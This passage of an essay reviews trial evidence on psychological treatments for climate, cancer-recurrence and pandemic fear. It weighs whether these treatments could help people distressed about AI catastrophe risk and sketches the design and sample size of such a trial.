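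The Irish trial shows why it is useful to assess these outcomes separately. A climate campaigner might call the programme a success because the girls became more capable and more motivated, but a parent whose daughter had started to brood might disagree. Judging the programme overall would require deciding how much anxiety a given amount of motivation is worth, which can't be done with statistics alone.

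*Climate-Related and Nature-Based Interventions for Mental Health* (Brandt, De Prisco and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger review, combining 28 earlier reviews that covered 344 studies. It examined 91 links between a type of treatment and an outcome, and rated the evidence as moderately credible for ten and as low or very low for the rest. The moderately credible results the review highlights are for nature-based activities, which reduced tension (0.87), fatigue (0.80) and negative feelings (0.51) and improved well-being (0.40). None of these results was about the effects of climate change. There was very little data on psychological treatments that did address climate hazards, and that evidence got the lowest rating.

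The review offers decent evidence that time in nature improves people's mood, but almost none about climate distress. A frightened person may well enjoy a walk in the woods and sleep better afterwards, yet the Irish girls, who went to the woods after a month of messages about the climate, came back more anxious. Brandt and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024, before the Irish and Quebec trials appeared. They included only reviews that pooled results statistically, so a single trial like the Swedish one could count only if one of those reviews had covered it. They conclude that, for now, anyone planning mental health care around climate change has to rely mostly on evidence from other problems.

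### Trials under way

The most useful new results should come from Germany, where researchers are testing a programme called CliMACT on people aged 14 to 25. It combines acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) with compassion-focused therapy. Participants have three sessions with a mental health professional, in person or by video, and for six weeks they use a phone app to record how they feel several times a day. If their mood is clearly worse than usual for them, the app immediately offers a short exercise.

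*Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a first trial to check whether the programme is practical and look for early signs of benefit. According to ISRCTN's *Feasibility of a digital training for mental health promotion in young people* (2024), 52 people took part and the trial ended in August 2025. Fleck and colleagues expected to publish the results in 2026.

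The full trial is recruiting until the end of December 2026 and should finish in May 2027. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Efficacy of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion in youth* (2025), describes several improvements on the earlier studies. Participants must have fairly high scores for both distress and impairment, so they have room to improve, unlike the children in Quebec. The researchers will follow both groups for three months after the training. They will measure impairment, including disrupted sleep, separately from distress, and will also record what participants do for the environment.

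The comparison group gets care as usual, meaning access to whatever doctors, counsellors and social services are available locally. This is fairer than asking people to wait, but many of them may get no extra help, while the CliMACT group gets three sessions and an app. The staff who carry out the assessments won't know who is in which group. Participants will know, and they fill in the main outcome questionnaire themselves, so keeping the staff unaware won't remove the effect of expectation.

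The registration predicts that climate distress "will be higher in the experimental condition", although the programme is meant to help people manage distress. This is almost certainly a mistake, but the researchers should correct it before the results arrive. After the Irish trial, readers have reason to want them to commit in advance to whether higher or lower distress counts as success.

Two smaller studies won't establish whether a treatment works. Cosh, Bartik and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, plan to test whether a programme called Bee Well is acceptable and practical for rural Australian children with eco-anxiety who have lived through natural hazards. Clinical Trials Finder lists *Effect of Peer Education on Climate Change Awareness and Anxiety*, a study that began in April 2026 and will compare the anxiety of 65 nursing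 students in Istanbul before and after the teaching.

A trial needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect of 0.5 standard deviations. It needs about 175 in each group to detect an effect of 0.3, which may be more realistic when the comparison group also gets attention. No completed trial of a treatment for people who sought help with climate distress has come close to either number.

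## Whether evidence from climate, illness and pandemic fear applies to AI

Even a large and successful climate trial would leave open whether the same treatment helps people who are frightened of AI. The argument that it would has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Treatments have reduced people's distress about real threats.
2. They did so by changing how people live with an uncertain danger that they can only partly control.
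3. AI-risk distress comes from a danger of the same kind.
4. So these treatments should reduce AI-risk distress too.

### Treatment for fear of cancer and the pandemic

Climate research offers little evidence that psychological treatment works beyond one small Swedish trial, but cancer research offers much more. Many people who have had cancer fear that it will return or get worse, and doctors can't honestly promise that it won't. *Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues, 2019) pooled 23 controlled trials with 2,965 patients and survivors. Treatment reduced this fear by 0.33 standard deviations immediately afterwards (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.46) and by 0.28 at follow-up, about seven months later on average. An effect of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen treated person would be less afraid than a randomly chosen untreated person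 about 59 per cent of the time.

A newer review of 61 randomised trials, *Effectiveness Comparisons of Various Psychological Therapies for Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (2026), reports much larger effects: 0.71 for CBT and between 1.78 and 2.68 for a therapy called Cancer and Living Meaningfully. An effect of 2.68 would mean that the treated person is less afraid 97 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe for a talking therapy. Until the gap is explained, the smaller figure from Tauber and colleagues is a safer guide.

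Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of acceptance and commitment therapy on fear of progression*, tested ACT with 108 breast cancer patients in Shanghai who were having a precise form of radiotherapy. All scored at least 34, the threshold for fear that needs treatment, on a scale from 12 to 60. Half received usual care, which included a handbook, educational videos and emotional support from staff. The other half also attended five group ACT sessions over two and a half weeks.

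| Average fear score | Before | Just after | 1 month later | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT and usual care | 36.9 | 30.5 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Usual care only | 37.2 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 32.1 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

ACT helped, but patients who had only usual care also improved by about five points, and their average score ended below the threshold. The ACT group's scores fell by about eight points, and the therapy accounted for less than half of that improvement.

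The pandemic trials also found benefits. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aminoff, Sellén and colleagues, 2021) reported on a trial of 52 Swedish adults whose mental health problems had begun or worsened during the pandemic. Half did a seven-week ICBT programme and half went on a wait-list. The treated group did better on depression (effect size 0.63), anxiety (0.82) and stress (1.04), but not on quality of life or insomnia.

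This programme had much the same format as the Swedish climate one, which had no significant effect on anxiety. Both trials were so small that the difference in results could be due to chance. Some of the pandemic participants may also have been struggling with isolation or money more than with fear of the virus. Larger bodies of evidence suggest smaller benefits. *Meta-Analysis of Psychological Interventions for Reducing Stress, Anxiety, and Depression*, which covered university students during the pandemic, pooled six trials of online programmes and found that they reduced stress, with an effect size of 0.36.

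Treatment therefore does reduce distress about real threats, though probably by a small amount on average.

### What brings the fear down

Some evidence suggests that treatment works by changing how people respond to their fear. Tauber and colleagues found an effect size of 0.42 for therapies that address the process of worrying, such as ACT, and 0.24 for traditional CBT, which focuses more on what people believe. Nobody randomly assigned patients to one type or the other, so the trials may have differed in other ways. But the result is encouraging for treating distress about AI, because a therapist would find it hard to dispute a client's estimate of the risk from AI.

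In a fairer test, *Randomized trial of ConquerFear*, Butow, Turner and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 222 cancer survivors to relaxation training or to ConquerFear, a therapy that teaches people to direct their attention, accept uncertainty and set goals based on their values. ConquerFear reduced fear more than relaxation did, and the difference remained six months later. By then, according to The ASCO Post, fear scores had fallen by 27.2 points with ConquerFear and 17.8 with relaxation. Time, a therapist's attention and learning to relax may therefore explain about two-thirds of the improvement with ConquerFear. Fewer intrusive thoughts and changes in people's beliefs about worry accounted for part of its extra benefit.

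Other results fit this explanation less well. In Shanghai, fear fell as soon as the sessions ended, but the ACT group didn't gain significantly more psychological flexibility (the ability to act on one's values despite painful thoughts) until three months later. If gains in flexibility had reduced the fear, they should have come first. Sun and colleagues did not test whether one caused the other.

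Treatment may also change what people believe. *E-Health Intervention for Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Lyhne, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested an online version of ConquerFear, with written guidance from psychologists, on 95 Danish survivors of bowel cancer. The treated group was less afraid after three months than people sent to a self-help website (0.62), but by six months the difference (0.38) could have been due to chance. During treatment, the treated group's average rating of the risk that their cancer would return fell from 56 to 42 out of 100. Most had been diagnosed about seven years earlier and were free of cancer, so they had probably been overestimating the risk, and some of their relief may have come from a more accurate belief. The study didn't track this rating in the comparison group, so it might have fallen without the programme.

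Which people distressed by AI risk would benefit from treatment depends on which of these explanations is right. If treatment changes how people respond to fear, it should help the programmer whose p(doom) is 30 per cent, whether or not that estimate is accurate. If it mainly corrects exaggerated estimates, it should help the librarian who took her 90 per cent estimate from one essay, but do little for someone who has already studied the arguments. If most of the benefit comes from having an attentive therapist, treatment should help with almost any fear. The treatments could therefore work for AI-risk distress even if the usual theory of why they work is partly wrong.

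Fear can also fall because the danger recedes. Crawford, King and colleagues (2024), in *Severe COVID anxiety among adults in the United Kingdom*, followed people who were so anxious about the virus in 2021 that they couldn't get on with their lives. Without the therapy the researchers were testing, their average anxiety score fell from 12.4 to 6.8 in six months (9 or more counts as severe). Restrictions were ending and vaccines were spreading, although some people would probably have improved anyway. People frightened of AI can't count on similar help from events, since several groups of forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner.

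### How the threats compare

Worries about different things seem to share some features. In *The Role of Metacognition, Intolerance of Uncertainty, and Cognitive‐Attentional Syndrome*, a study of 384 people who had had cancer, those who feared recurrence more also found uncertainty harder to bear and had more negative beliefs about worry itself. Intolerance of uncertainty is also linked to climate anxiety. Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, treated 82 people for excessive worry in general. Their programme reduced worry by 0.96 compared with a wait-list, and this reduction partly explained why people functioned better. Nobody seems to have done similar research on AI-risk distress.

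The threats themselves differ in ways that affect treatment.

| | Cancer returning | Pandemic | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on the odds? | Fairly well, for groups of similar patients | Poorly at first, then better | Yes on the warming, less on the worst outcomes | No |
| Have people already felt the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| When would it come? | Most often in the first few years | At once | Now, and worsening over decades | Within years, much later or never |
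| What can one person do? | Attend check-ups and take medication | Keep apart and get vaccinated | A little alone, more in a group | Very little, for most people |
| Do others share the fear? | Family and doctors usually understand it | Widely | Often | Many are concerned, but friends may dismiss it |
| Does anyone face it all day at work? | Seldom | Health workers | Scientists and campaigners | Safety researchers and campaigners |

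Therapists have no agreed estimate of AI risk to compare with a client's fear, whereas an oncologist can tell a cancer survivor roughly how often cancers like hers return. Reviewing the evidence on AI still makes sense for a client who hasn't done it. Techniques that don't depend on how likely the danger is, such as postponing worry or stepping back from a thought, should carry over to nearly everyone, but climate therapy that treats the danger as established may not carry over.

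Cancer survivors remember being ill, and the Swedish pandemic programme offered a module on difficult memories, but a person who fears extinction from AI has only imagined scenes to work with. They could write one down and read it aloud, as in exposure therapy, but the cancer and pandemic trials don't show that this would help with fear of AI. Relaxation and regular bedtimes don't depend on the cause of the fear, so they should apply to fear of AI too, although neither Swedish trial improved insomnia.

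**Timing.** Going back to a hobby such as football is good advice whether a catastrophe is five years away or fifty. A short course of treatment may be less suitable, because a client can finish it feeling better and then read an alarming forecast a month later, so therapists could plan follow-up sessions. Someone who expects to die within a few years might get more from psychological therapies for people with advanced cancer, which help them find meaning when death is near, though the therapist would need to remember that this client's expectation comes from a forecast and not a terminal diagnosis.

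**What one person can do.** Survivors can learn to check for symptoms sensibly. For one woman in the Danish trial, the lesson on self-examination made her fear worse but also led to a diagnosis of severe endometriosis. AI has no equivalent of a scan, so the programmer can't find out whether he is safe by checking the headlines. During the pandemic, a therapist could point to official guidance when a client was taking extreme precautions, but with AI the therapist and client have to agree on a sensible limit themselves. Planning practical steps should help people who have a realistic way to contribute, and acceptance should help everyone.

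Members of the Shanghai groups didn't have to convince each other that cancer was real. People whose friends and family don't understand their worry about AI might value a group even more than they did. Tauber and colleagues also found larger effects at follow-up for group treatment than for individual treatment. But an AI group would still need members with different views of how likely a catastrophe is.

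A programmer distressed by AI risk can limit herself to reading about AI once a week, but a safety researcher has to read about it for work, so strict limits mostly won't carry over to her. She could still set aside time for worry, stop work at a fixed hour and learn to be kinder to herself when she feels guilty, and those methods should carry over. The evidence is weakest for people who work on AI risk, because none of the cancer or pandemic trials described here set out to treat people whose job was to prevent the thing they feared.

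### A direct test

A trial could recruit adults whose fear of an AI catastrophe disrupts their sleep, work or relationships. A high fear score alone wouldn't qualify someone, because people can score high without the fear affecting their everyday lives. Lyhne and colleagues turned away 32 interested survivors for this reason. Anyone at immediate risk of suicide would get urgent care instead. The researchers would recruit both people who work on AI risk and people who don't, and randomise each set separately so that both treatment groups had the same mix.

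One group would have eight weekly video sessions combining CBT and ACT, and the other would have eight sessions of relaxation and supportive conversation with equally experienced therapists. No therapist would try to change anyone's p(doom). After the first session, participants would rate how much they expected to benefit, to check that both groups were equally hopeful. Both groups would start in the same weeks, so that a frightening news story would affect them equally.

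| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Distress (main outcome) | A questionnaire on fear, grief, guilt and hopelessness about AI, with no questions about coping |
| Functioning | The Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which Crawford and colleagues used, and a sleep diary |
| Accuracy of belief | Forecasts that events will soon settle, and a summary of the best arguments on each side |
| Action | Hours and money given, and how useful independent raters judge the work to be |

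The researchers would have to develop and test the distress questionnaire first. They would also record p(doom), with a fixed outcome and date, but wouldn't count a lower number as an improvement. To measure accuracy, they could ask each participant to forecast twenty events due within six months, such as whether a parliament will pass a particular AI law, and score each forecast:

score = (forecast − result)²

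A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 80 per cent would score 0.64 and a forecast of 30 per cent would score 0.09, which is better. Good short-term forecasts wouldn't prove that a person was right about extinction. But if treatment made people complacent about AI in general, their forecasts might get worse.

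Participants would answer the questionnaires at the end of treatment and three, six and twelve months later. The main result would be the distress score at six months. Nobody would switch groups during that year. Short questionnaires every two weeks during treatment would show whether people became better at living with uncertainty before their distress fell, and whether their distress fell even when their p(doom) stayed the same.

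To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, the trial would need:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175 people per group

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Lyhne and colleagues had lost 27 per cent of their participants by three months. A study with the same loss would need to enrol about 240 people per group, or 480 in all.

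With 175 people left in each group, the trial could also test whether treatment makes people less active, which the Swedish climate trial was too small to settle. If both groups were equally active on average, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.21 standard deviations either side of zero, so the researchers could rule out a larger reduction.

However, the effect may be smaller than 0.3. In 19 of the 23 trials that Tauber and colleagues pooled, the comparison group received no attention from a therapist, whereas here both groups would receive the same amount. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 392 people per group, before allowing for dropout.

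Recruiting enough people for a trial on AI distress would be hard. Lyhne and colleagues wanted at least 246 participants but enrolled only 103 after inviting nearly 10,000 survivors. An AI trial would probably have to recruit in several countries and use therapists licensed in each.

Research could sensibly begin with a pilot like that of Crawford and colleagues, which assigned 40 people with severe COVID anxiety to either CBT or usual care. Of the 21 offered CBT, 17 attended at least four sessions, and 36 of the 40 participants answered the questionnaires six months later. Functioning improved by 9.7 points with CBT and 1.0 with usual care, though 40 people are too few to establish how well the treatment works. A pilot of that size for AI-risk distress would show whether people join, keep attending and find the questions sensible before anyone funds a trial of 480.
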